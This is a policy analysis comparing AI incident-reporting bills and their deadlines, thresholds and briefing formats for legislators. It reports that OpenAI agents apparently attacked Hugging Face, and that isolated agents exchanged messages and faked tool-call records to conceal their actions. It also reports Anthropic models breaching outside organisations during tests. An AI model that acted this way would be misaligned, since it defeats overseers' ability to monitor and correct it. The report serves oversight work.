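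The harm trigger in the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 is also ambiguous. Suppose a model helps someone release a toxin that kills 40 people. A developer could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the definition requires more than 50 casualties. A regulator could answer that the release put far more than 50 people at risk and that the harm resulted from that risk.

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". An engineer might apply the phrase to any model that escapes the computing environment its developer confined it to, while a company lawyer might reserve it for a model that nobody can shut down. The engineer's reading would produce far more reports.

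Moran's list is the longest of the four. It includes findings about cyberattacks, faster AI research, and capabilities that could help people without expertise acquire weapons. It also includes near misses, where serious harm was reasonably likely and the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing it. For example, a developer would have to report an intruder who reached the weights and failed to copy them only because a connection dropped. The Secretary could add further categories by regulation.

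The texts also differ on events that begin inside a test. The FRONTIER Act has a test exclusion only in its deception trigger, and it covers only tests designed to provoke deception. Moran's bill excludes behaviour that a developer elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act the same way in production. The AI Kill Switch Act has the broadest exclusion, for anything that happens during structured testing. Developers find many of the most worrying behaviours in tests, so an exclusion this broad removes much of the early warning. With no exclusion, a developer that tests its models rigorously would file more reports than one that doesn't, and might look more dangerous as a result.

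### The two deadlines

| Text | Developer to government | Government to legislators, on one incident | Government to legislators, on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | None for the incident itself; 3 days after an emergency order | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2028; report on orders every six months |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, or sooner for an imminent or ongoing risk | 48 hours for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm; 30 days for supplements and possibly other reports | None |
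| SB 53 | 15 days | Optional, with no deadline | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No fixed deadline | Yearly report from a new state office |

The developer's reporting deadline runs from a different moment in each measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, it runs from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and under Moran's bill, from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A company that wanted more time could say that it had discovered only an anomaly and was still investigating, but this would be harder to argue under the reasonable-belief tests.

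The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These reports go to law enforcement or, in California, to another suitable authority. Neither text requires anyone to tell legislators within 24 hours.

#### Notices under the FRONTIER Act

Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to give Congress only a yearly account of the incidents reviewed. That account would be anonymised and aggregated, and would leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. No provision requires the Under Secretary to tell Congress about a particular incident when it happens.

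Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get prompt notice only if the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order, which could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order up to 90. Within three days of issuing or renewing an order, the Secretary would have to send the committees a copy, the reasons for it and any technical assessment. The Secretary would have to notify them again within seven days if the order lapsed or if the Secretary or a court changed or ended it. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says Congress would receive each order and semiannual reports.

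This notice is full and fast, but Congress receives it only if the Secretary decides to issue an order. The bill sets no deadline for that decision, and the Secretary may have good reasons not to issue one. If a foreign intelligence service had copied a model's weights, for example, ordering the American developer to stop using the model would not get them back. The Secretary might then issue no order, and Congress would learn of one of the gravest incidents on the list only as part of a yearly total.

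The notices would go to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both chambers' Judiciary committees. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes House Energy and Commerce as the committee of jurisdiction for various technology matters, and both Obernolte and Trahan sit on it. The House Science Committee, to which the bill was also referred, would not receive the notices. The intelligence committees would not receive them either, even though the notices may include a classified annex.

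#### Notices under the AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill is the only one of the four texts that requires an official to tell legislators about a single incident within days. The Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten people, namely the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chairs of six committees (House Science, House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce, Senate Energy, and the intelligence committee of each chamber). The list leaves out the senior minority members of those committees, so eight of the ten recipients would always come from the party that controls their chamber. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. A Commerce Secretary from the other party would have some reason to read the triggers narrowly.

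The 48-hour duty applies to any report from a developer "that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". The bill does not define serious harm. Moran's office describes the duty more broadly in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, saying it covers the most serious incidents, including evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself. The bill has no separate category for self-improvement, so a finding of it would qualify only if it also presented an imminent or ongoing risk. Many such findings would instead concern what later models might do.

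A second clause requires the Secretary to inform the same people within 30 days of receiving any report submitted under "paragraph (2)". Given the clause's position in the bill, this literally means the paragraph on supplemental reports, so the Secretary would have to tell Congress about updates to an ordinary incident but not about the original report. The drafters may have meant the paragraph that lists reportable activity, which has the same number in another subsection. The clause would then cover every report.

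#### Notices under the state laws

SB 53 leaves early notice to officials' discretion. California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may send an individual incident report to the Legislature, but must first give strong weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The yearly report is compulsory, and California's official list of agency reports, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives its first due date as 1 January 2027 and shows none filed so far.

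A federal law could reduce what these state reports contain. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated rule is treated as complying with the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to the state. The office's yearly report can include only what it has reviewed, so it might have little to tell the Legislature. The July text of the FRONTIER Act goes further and would stop states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on developers. It would let state attorneys general, but not state legislatures, opt in to receive the federal reports.

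Under Trahan's November summary, state laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reports. California's incident rules might not qualify, since their 15-day deadline and injury requirement are both weaker than the July text's terms.

### The Hugging Face breach under each text

We can compare the deadlines using the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack. OpenAI made this finding public on 21 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's chronology.

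The dates below assume that each text was in force, covered the model and counted the breach as reportable. They also assume that OpenAI's time to report started on 20 July and that everyone used all the time the law allowed. For yearly reports, the calculation uses the next 1 January.

| Text and circumstances | Government hears by | Legislators hear by | Days after 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, with an emergency order on 23 July | 23 July | 26 July | 6 |
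| AI Incident Reporting Act, imminent or ongoing risk | 27 July | 29 July | 9 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, other cases, if the 30-day clause covers first reports | 27 July | 26 August | 37 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, other cases, on the literal reading | 27 July | No date for the first report | None |
| FRONTIER Act, no emergency order | 23 July | 1 January 2027 | 165 |
| SB 53 | 4 August | 1 January 2027 | 165 |
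| RAISE Act, if its yearly report is also due on 1 January | 23 July | 1 January 2027 | 165 |

A shorter deadline for developers barely helps legislators. The government would hear 12 days earlier under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53. Without an emergency order, however, legislators would hear on the same day in January under either one. The yearly reports would be anonymised, so a reader might recognise the Hugging Face case only if they had seen press coverage of it.

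The 165-day figure is optimistic because the yearly reports under the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 cover incidents that officials have reviewed. If officials had not finished reviewing the case when they compiled the report, it could slip to the following year and reach legislators on 1 January 2028, 530 days after OpenAI traced the attack. The first report under the FRONTIER Act is due on that date in any case.

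The 29 July date depends on whether the risk counted as imminent or ongoing. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its agents, so a Commerce official could reasonably conclude that the risk was neither. Another could just as reasonably say that it continued until the company understood the cause. The choice would move the notice by four weeks, or remove it altogether if the literal reading of the 30-day clause is right.

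None of these deadlines would have run during the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery. Hugging Face knew sooner that someone had attacked it. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both provide a channel for the public to report incidents, and Hugging Face could have used one by 16 July. However, officials would not have had to review the report, because both texts make reviewing public reports optional.

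It is doubtful that the breach would count under California's SB 53. Public accounts mention no death or bodily injury, which the loss-of-control and model-weights triggers require, and nothing suggests harm on a catastrophic scale. That leaves only the deception trigger. SB 53 was already in force in July and was the only one of the four texts that applied, so OpenAI may have had no duty under any of them to report the year's best-known AI incident.

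OpenAI made its public statement before every date in the table. The deadlines would have mattered if the company had stayed silent.

### Early notices and complete ones

An early notice is more likely to be wrong. A notice about Hugging Face on 16 July could have told legislators that someone had attacked a widely used platform, but nobody had yet connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. Even on 20 July, OpenAI had found only a likely connection. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A legislator who waited for those reports would have had a far better account, but five weeks later. Under the slower path in Moran's bill, the official notice could have arrived on the same day that the reports became available online to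 anyone.

How much the delay matters depends on what legislators would do with the time. Agencies and companies, not legislators, contain incidents. That is a good reason to give the developer 72 hours and a weaker reason to give the Secretary only 48. Few decisions in Congress depend on whether a committee chair hears of an incident three days sooner.

A delay of several weeks matters more, because in that time officials may restrict a model, decline to restrict it, or advise other companies that the danger has passed. A committee that hears early can ask about those choices while officials can still change them. It can also tell the developer to keep records that the company may otherwise routinely delete. If the notice comes in late August, Congress is also usually in recess.

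Errors in early notices do damage too. Suppose the Secretary tells ten congressional leaders that a foreign government has stolen a model, and a week later the developer finds that an employee had copied the files to the wrong server. Some of the ten may already have called for sanctions. After two or three cases like that, recipients would discount the notices, and officials would become reluctant to send them. If notices were due a few days after the government receives the report, officials could do a basic check with the developer and still notify legislators well ahead of any full investigation.

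### Low thresholds and high ones

A low threshold catches warnings before any harm occurs, but it also produces reports of things that turn out not to matter. Moran's capability triggers could produce especially many reports because a capability, unlike a theft, persists. Once a company's models could materially help with cyberattacks, each new model it released might require another report, so the company could file several a year without anything having gone wrong.

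Penalties also encourage over-reporting. A developer that breached the reporting rules would face up to $1 million per violation under the FRONTIER Act and up to $2 million under Moran's bill, and each day would count as a separate violation. Neither bill sets a specific penalty for reporting something trivial, so a cautious company would report doubtful cases and leave the government to sort them.

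High thresholds produce few reports, but they also make a lack of reported incidents hard to interpret. If California's first yearly report lists no critical safety incidents, legislators won't be able to tell from it whether developers had a safe year or thieves copied several sets of model weights without causing an injury that anyone could trace to the thefts.

Much of this difficulty goes away if the law sets a separate threshold for each step. A low threshold for reports to the government lets technical staff compare weak signals across companies, and most of those signals won't reach committee chairs if the threshold for notifying legislators is higher. Moran's bill already works roughly like this. Its weakness is that the higher threshold is a vague phrase which the Secretary would interpret, and nobody outside the department could see which reports fell below it.

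A drafter could reduce that discretion by naming the events that always require a notice. Confirmed theft of model weights is the obvious candidate, because it is fairly easy to define, it should be rare, and no later action can fully reverse it. Another is a loss of control that affects systems outside the developer's own. The Secretary could keep some discretion over all other incidents, and the yearly report could include the number of incident reports the department received and the number it passed on. A large gap would give a committee a reason to ask questions.

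### First notices and supplements

Reporting rules usually balance speed and accuracy through a short first notice followed by supplements. Federal cybersecurity law similarly requires notice to Congress within seven days of a major incident at an agency, with more detail later. All three texts with published reporting rules apply this approach to developers. Under Moran's bill, the first report may be incomplete, but developers must supplement it as material information emerges. The FRONTIER Act provides for amendments "as necessary", and SB 53 permits an amended report but doesn't require one.

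The idea of following up on a first report is much less developed for legislators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the committees would receive follow-up on emergency orders but not on incidents. Moran's bill gives the Secretary up to 30 days to pass on a supplement. If a developer discovered on the third day that its first report was badly wrong, ten congressional leaders could still believe that report for another month. A correction to a 48-hour notice should reach its recipients about as fast as the notice did.

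Supplemental reports also take time. For each one, the developer's engineers and lawyers must agree on wording and the government's technical staff must check it, usually while they are still dealing with the incident. A long investigation could produce a dozen updates, most of them minor, and the Secretary would have to tell Congress about all of them because the 30-day clause in Moran's bill covers "any" supplemental report.

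Readers also tend to remember the first version. A member who has described an incident in a speech or interview has little incentive to correct that account, and a supplement that arrives weeks later competes with newer business for members' attention. The first notice should therefore separate what the government has confirmed from what the developer has asserted, even if that leaves only two or three confirmed facts.

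Neither bill requires anyone to tell legislators when a case has closed. Without a final notice, a committee cannot tell whether the updates stopped because the developer fixed the problem or because officials moved on. A deadline of, say, 90 days for a final account or a statement that the investigation continues would add one document per incident and give the committee a date to follow up.

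## How information reaches the government centre

Officials can brief legislators only on what their offices have learned. Most information about an advanced model originates in the company that built it, and it can reach a government centre by seven routes.

| Channel | What it reveals | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Events that match a legal trigger | The developer, which judges whether the event matches | Events the company has not noticed or thinks minor |
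| Voluntary testing agreements | What a model can do, sometimes before release | The developer, which can decline or withdraw | Incidents, and models the company does not submit |
| Outside assessors | Whether a company's safeguards are adequate | The assessor, within the access it gets | Smaller developers, and events between reports |
| Employees | Internal disputes, near misses and warnings that managers ignored | The individual, who may lose a job | Anything outside that person's own work |
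| Members of the public | Harm outside the company | The victim or researcher who noticed it | The cause |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign theft, and foreign developers' progress | The agency that collected the information | Most accidents inside US companies |
| Foreign institutes | Separate test results, and incidents reported abroad | The institute and its government | Whatever the institute may not share |

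CAISI depends for information on voluntary agreements, contacts in other agencies and its own tests of models that anyone can download. The federal government used to require developers to share safety test results, but the Trump administration cancelled those requirements, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

### Reports developers would have to file

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the date of a critical safety incident, why it qualifies as one and whether it involved a model in use inside the company. The bill itself does not require logs, the number of systems affected or the steps the company took to contain the problem, though the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more by regulation. Without such a regulation, a developer could comply with a one-page report, and the Under Secretary's staff would have to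 ask for the rest.

The duty in the bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a smaller model that became dangerous through better training methods would stay exempt. Developers also know little about copies they do not run. Once a company has released a model's weights for download, the company may have no record of an accident on someone else's computers.

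The bill has a separate reporting requirement for models that a company uses internally. Developers use new models for coding and research before releasing them, but the public report that the bill requires for each new model is due only on release. To cover the earlier period, each large frontier developer would, at least every three months, send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

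Three months is a long time between summaries in this industry. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told a reporter in a story carried by KSL that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". A company could build, use and replace a model before the next summary is due. A developer could also agree on a different "reasonable" schedule with the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no maximum interval.

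The summaries may also contain little evidence. The developer would run the tests, write the assessment and then condense it, and the FRONTIER Act does not list what the summary must contain. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements applies only to the public report on a new model. A general criminal statute covers lies to federal agencies, but a company can mislead by leaving out a bad result without stating anything false.

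The bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass these summaries to Congress, and the yearly report to legislators covers only incidents. Officials could therefore receive four summaries a year from each large developer on the ongoing risk of catastrophe without the committees receiving any of them.

Trahan's revision may bring the government more information through this channel. According to Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents. Companies would also face disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with few people involved.

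H.R. 9333, the flaw-reporting bill from the House Science Committee, relies on companies' willingness to report. NIST would run the programme in consultation with CISA and gather reports from different sectors. A flaw would belong in the database even if nobody had used it to cause harm, such as a phrase, found by a researcher, that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

Such a programme could show which weaknesses recur across many products, including those far too small for the FRONTIER Act to cover. But a company that expects a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer its worst case, so legislators could learn very little from the number of entries about how often serious incidents happen. An increase might even be good news, if it came from more companies reporting.

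### Outside assessors

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Each developer would have to give this assessor timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the assessor would have to describe in its report any important limit on its access.

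The assessor would report at least every six months. It would send the report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes to a final version before officials saw it. Each report would describe the methods used, identify any serious weakness and recommend corrections. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to send a supplement.

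Emergencies follow a faster route. If an assessor determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. For example, if an assessor sees alarming results on 1 March and concludes on 10 March that the risk is imminent, the referral is due by 13 March. If the Secretary issues an order on 20 March, the committees must be told by 23 March. If the Secretary decides against an order, the bill does not require anyone to tell the committees about the referral.

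The test for a referral is also hard to apply. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would therefore have to weigh, for example, possible medical discoveries against the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Engineers have no special expertise in that comparison, and two who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether to alert the Secretary.

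An assessor who found a contained theft of model weights might not have to report it quickly either. The assessor must issue a supplement only if the theft undermines an earlier finding, a recommended correction or the company's own account of its fixes. Assessors may refer violations of the bill's section on independent verification to the Attorney General, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The assessor could mention the theft in the next regular report, up to six months later.

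The developer would choose and pay the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to avoid offending its client. To counter this, the bill includes licensing and conflict-of-interest rules. The GAO would also report each year on the market for assessors and their independence to two committees. Legislators could also read a redacted version of each assessment, which the developer would have to publish within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

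If Congress enacted the same terms in early 2027, the six-monthly reports might not begin until the second half of 2028. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year after the first assessor with spare capacity received a licence.

### What developers show CAISI now

CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They build on agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

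According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements with AI developers let the government evaluate models before and after their public release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

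An evaluation of this kind covers a model's capabilities, so it would not normally uncover an intruder in the company's network or an agent that had escaped its test environment. The public description of the agreements includes information-sharing but no duty to report incidents.

It is unclear whether the results may be shared with Congress. NIST's announcement refers to a "clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities and to feedback from evaluators across government, but not to legislators. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page under the name it had adopted by November, does not mention them either. These omissions neither permit nor forbid disclosure. A director who wanted to withhold a result could still cite a confidentiality clause, so a committee should ask to see the agreements themselves.

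A law requiring the director to brief Congress would generally override a promise in a contract. But developers participate voluntarily, so one that disliked the arrangement could stop supplying unreleased models. CAISI might then have fewer results to share with Congress. This risk would probably be smaller if legislators first agreed on how to protect what companies submit.

The centre's choice of subjects also limits what it learns. On its page, the centre promises to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but it omits loss of control, which was the main concern in several of the year's incidents.

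Legislators have also had trouble seeing the results CAISI does produce. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. By November the centre had no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the findings. Others think closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

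The terms of the newer voluntary access scheme, under the June executive order, are even harder to judge. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

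### Employees and the public

Employees can reveal what formal reports leave out, such as a warning a manager ignored or a test the company stopped early, but they take a personal risk in doing so. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", KSL reported. That is their side of an employment dispute, but it may discourage colleagues who believe it from speaking up.

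The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not protect employees who report concerns. An employee could use the confidential channel that the bill creates for the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing someone it suspected of doing so. California's SB 53 does protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk and tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a problem may not qualify. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

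An employee who reports a concern usually knows only part of the situation and can misread it. A centre should treat the report as a reason to request documents, and check it before repeating it to legislators as fact.

Members of the public have the opposite problem. If an AI agent copies a hospital's records, the hospital knows about the damage before anyone else but may not know whose model was involved. Its report becomes far more useful if someone can match it to a developer's records, so the centre has good reason to read public reports promptly. The FRONTIER Act would leave this optional.

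### Intelligence agencies and foreign institutes

An intelligence agency that monitors a foreign government might discover that the government has copied a company's model, even if the company never finds out. Intelligence agencies can also monitor foreign developers who would never sign an agreement with CAISI. NIST lists the intelligence community among the centre's partners for evaluations, along with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The agency that collected the information decides who may read it and may refuse permission to pass it on.

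CAISI needs no permission to test a model that its developer has published for download. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released this way in June 2026. CAISI can therefore examine some foreign systems directly, though not those that foreign companies keep private.

The new Super Intelligence Force may change who hears from companies first. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and reports directly to the President and the White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI's page still describes the centre as the industry's primary point of contact. A company with a problem to report could go to either body, and a briefing duty on CAISI's director would not cover what the company told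 only the force.

Foreign institutes can sometimes have more information than CAISI. According to Associated Press figures, the UK institute's annual budget is roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. European officials could therefore have a mandatory report about an American model even if no one had sent that report to CAISI.

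Sharing depends on trust and on each side's confidentiality rules. An institute that gives CAISI a sensitive result will usually expect a say in who else sees it, including members of Congress. CAISI's instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments may also hinder sharing. The EU AI Office could provide information, but it is also the kind of regulator those instructions describe.

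### Disclosure delays in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in its own statement on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest test had taken place between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure, depending on its date in April. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident that had taken place in May, roughly four months earlier.

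Both delays are measured from the event to the public statement. Legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred, so a deadline might have shortened the wait by months or hardly at all. Companies may also tell CAISI privately before they tell the public, so legislators cannot work out from a press statement when the government first knew.

Ten House members objected to this in a letter of 15 September to Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the letter, and its signers included Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu. They cited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", MeriTalk reported. They also pointed out that OpenAI had been unaware of its model's attack on Hugging Face for about a week, according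 to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections.

Developers can fairly answer a charge of secrecy by saying that they disclosed incidents voluntarily, when no federal law required it. That does not answer the letter's complaint about selective disclosure, because a company that has disclosed three incidents may have had three or thirty. Voluntary disclosure can also disadvantage more candid companies, since the letter criticised three developers that had reported problems but could not criticise any that had stayed silent. Requiring all developers to disclose incidents would remove that disadvantage.

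### Checking a developer's account

If the developer agrees, a centre that receives a report can compare it with logs, interview the people involved, repeat the relevant tests or bring in an outside investigator. Otherwise, most of these steps require legal powers that CAISI does not have.

Logs are the best place to start, but they can be wrong. In their review of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had also explored ways to conceal or falsify records of what they did. The reviewers found successfully faked tool calls, which are records of a model using another program, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, MeriTalk reports. They described the faking as small-scale, but a centre should still compare a model's own transcripts with records the model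 could not alter, such as network traffic or the victim's server logs. It would need a subpoena or a statutory right of access to obtain these from an unwilling company.

Interviews can show why staff dismissed an alert or waited to escalate it. Employees may speak freely, refuse, or bring a company lawyer who answers for them. Only an official with the power to compel testimony can require an answer, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no general power to do so.

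Repeat tests need the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards as during the incident. Under the voluntary agreements, the developer decides whether to supply the model again. The tests also need enough runs to catch rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in one run out of fifty, a centre that repeats the test ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failure to reproduce the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated. Reproducing it shows what the model can do, but doesn't prove what it did during the incident.

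An outside investigator brings staff and expertise that a small centre lacks. The METR and Redwood review shows how much such an investigator can find when a company opens its records. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of the biggest developers after an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for companies that refused. The bill would also entitle the Under Secretary to see unredacted assessments and the material behind them, but its list of penalties does not cover failure to provide them. Neither requirement would apply to smaller frontier developers, even after a critical safety incident.

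All four checks depend on evidence that a company might routinely delete. The bill would make developers keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it has no similar rule for raw incident logs. A power to order a company to preserve its logs and a copy of the model would cost little and be less intrusive than a power to seize them. It would be most useful in the first few days, before officials know whether they will need a stronger power.

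## What a briefing should contain

After checking a developer's account of an incident, a government centre may hold thousands of pages of logs, interview notes and test results, but a legislator may have ten minutes to read about it before a hearing. Officials therefore have to select the facts that bear on what the legislature can do, and say how reliable they are. An incident needs a different kind of document from a standing risk.

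### An incident briefing

Nine fields cover what legislators need after an incident, and they fit on one page.

| Field | What officials should write | Why legislators need it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The events in date order, and whether the cause was accident or misuse | An accident and an attack call for different responses |
| Discovery | When the event began, when the developer noticed and when the centre heard | Gaps between the dates point to weak monitoring or slow reporting |
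| Model and release | Which model, and who can use it | Release determines who can still switch the model off |
| Harm | Actual harm, then possible harm | A near miss may have caused no harm and still matter |
| Containment | What has stopped, who confirmed it and what nobody can undo | Stopping a model does not reverse what it did |
| Confidence | A rating for each main fact, with the reason | Members learn which facts they can safely repeat |
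| Unknowns | Open questions and the date of the next update | Readers may otherwise take silence for good news |
| Government action | What agencies did, and what they decided against | Legislators oversee the agencies |
| Decision | The choice the legislature faces, and by when | Members can act in time, or deliberately wait |

The discovery field needs three dates because a single date can hide the most important delay. In the Hugging Face case, a briefing that gave only the date of OpenAI's discovery would not show that the attack had begun nine days earlier.

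A briefing should cover how the model was released, because that limits what anyone can do next. If only the developer's staff use the model, the developer can shut it down. If customers reach it through the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off, though this disrupts people who rely on it. Once the weights are available for download, nobody can recall them, and legislators would do better to ask how to protect likely victims.

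Possible harm is the field that officials could most easily exaggerate, because one can imagine almost any security failure leading to a disaster. A sensible limit is to describe only the harm that would have followed if one identified thing had gone differently. For example, if an agent found a password to a hospital's patient records and did not use it, officials should report that without speculating about what a hostile government might have done with the records.

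The government action field should include decisions not to act, such as a decision not to issue an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would not require anyone to report such a decision to the committees.

In the decision field, the executive official only needs to describe the choice legislators face, such as whether to hold a hearing before a company resumes testing. The official can leave out any recommendation, which may make it seem less presumptuous to tell legislators what they have to decide. The correct entry will often be "none at present". *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises anyone gathering incident data to start from clear goals that support action. A briefing may still be worth sending if it has no bearing on any action, but legislators should be able to see from the page that it has none.

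### How published proposals compare

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), another CSET publication, lists components for compulsory incident reports: the type of event, the type of harm and its mechanism, severity, technical information, context, the people and organisations involved, the response and the ethical impact. Dixon and Frase based the list on a study of twelve AI databases and documents, along with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

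Much of this matches the template above. Dixon and Frase record whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, which safeguards were in place and what the company did afterwards. The harm field should also cover two of their severity factors, the number of people exposed and whether the victims can be restored to their earlier position. They don't propose a severity scale, arguing that people judge severity differently in different settings and that a scale needs more research. Officials should therefore describe the harm in plain terms rather than give it an undefined score.

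Dixon and Frase's list has no entry for confidence, open questions, government action or a pending decision. It asks for the event's start and end dates but not the date of discovery. These omissions are reasonable because they designed the list for reports to a government agency or similar body, which can investigate further. They expect some facts to be missing at first and recommend an independent agency to find them. The list also includes model cards and datasheets, which are standard descriptions of a model and its training data. The body receiving the reports needs these to compare incidents, but most legislators do not.

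Dixon and Frase also leave hazards, which they define as unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event, out of compulsory reporting because they worry that such reports would overwhelm the system. Briefings can be divided the same way. A near miss belongs in an incident briefing, while a model's newly discovered ability to help with weapons usually belongs in a briefing on standing risk, unless it is urgent.

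*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. Reports would cover whether an incident arose by itself or through deliberate misuse, and what harm it caused or could plausibly have caused. The hub would also accept reports of dangerous capabilities. Its forms would allow as much information as possible but require very little, so that companies are not afraid to use them.

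Optional fields make sense for a volunteer, who can decline to report at all. They would be a mistake in a briefing to legislators, because officials will be tempted to leave the embarrassing ones blank. Every field should be compulsory, with "not known" as an acceptable answer.

Other proposals are also written for an investigator or regulator. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, would use reports to make AI providers improve their security and safety procedures. A legislature seldom deals with one company's procedures, but it can ask whether the agency that oversees them is doing its job.

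### A standing risk briefing

A briefing on standing risk needs five fields.

| Field | What officials should write | Why legislators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | Results on the same tests over time, with a human comparison | A single score does not show how fast models are changing |
| Safeguards | How often, and how easily, testers got past them | A capable model is less dangerous if its protections hold |
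| Scenarios | The steps from a model's ability to mass harm | Each step is a place where a law could intervene |
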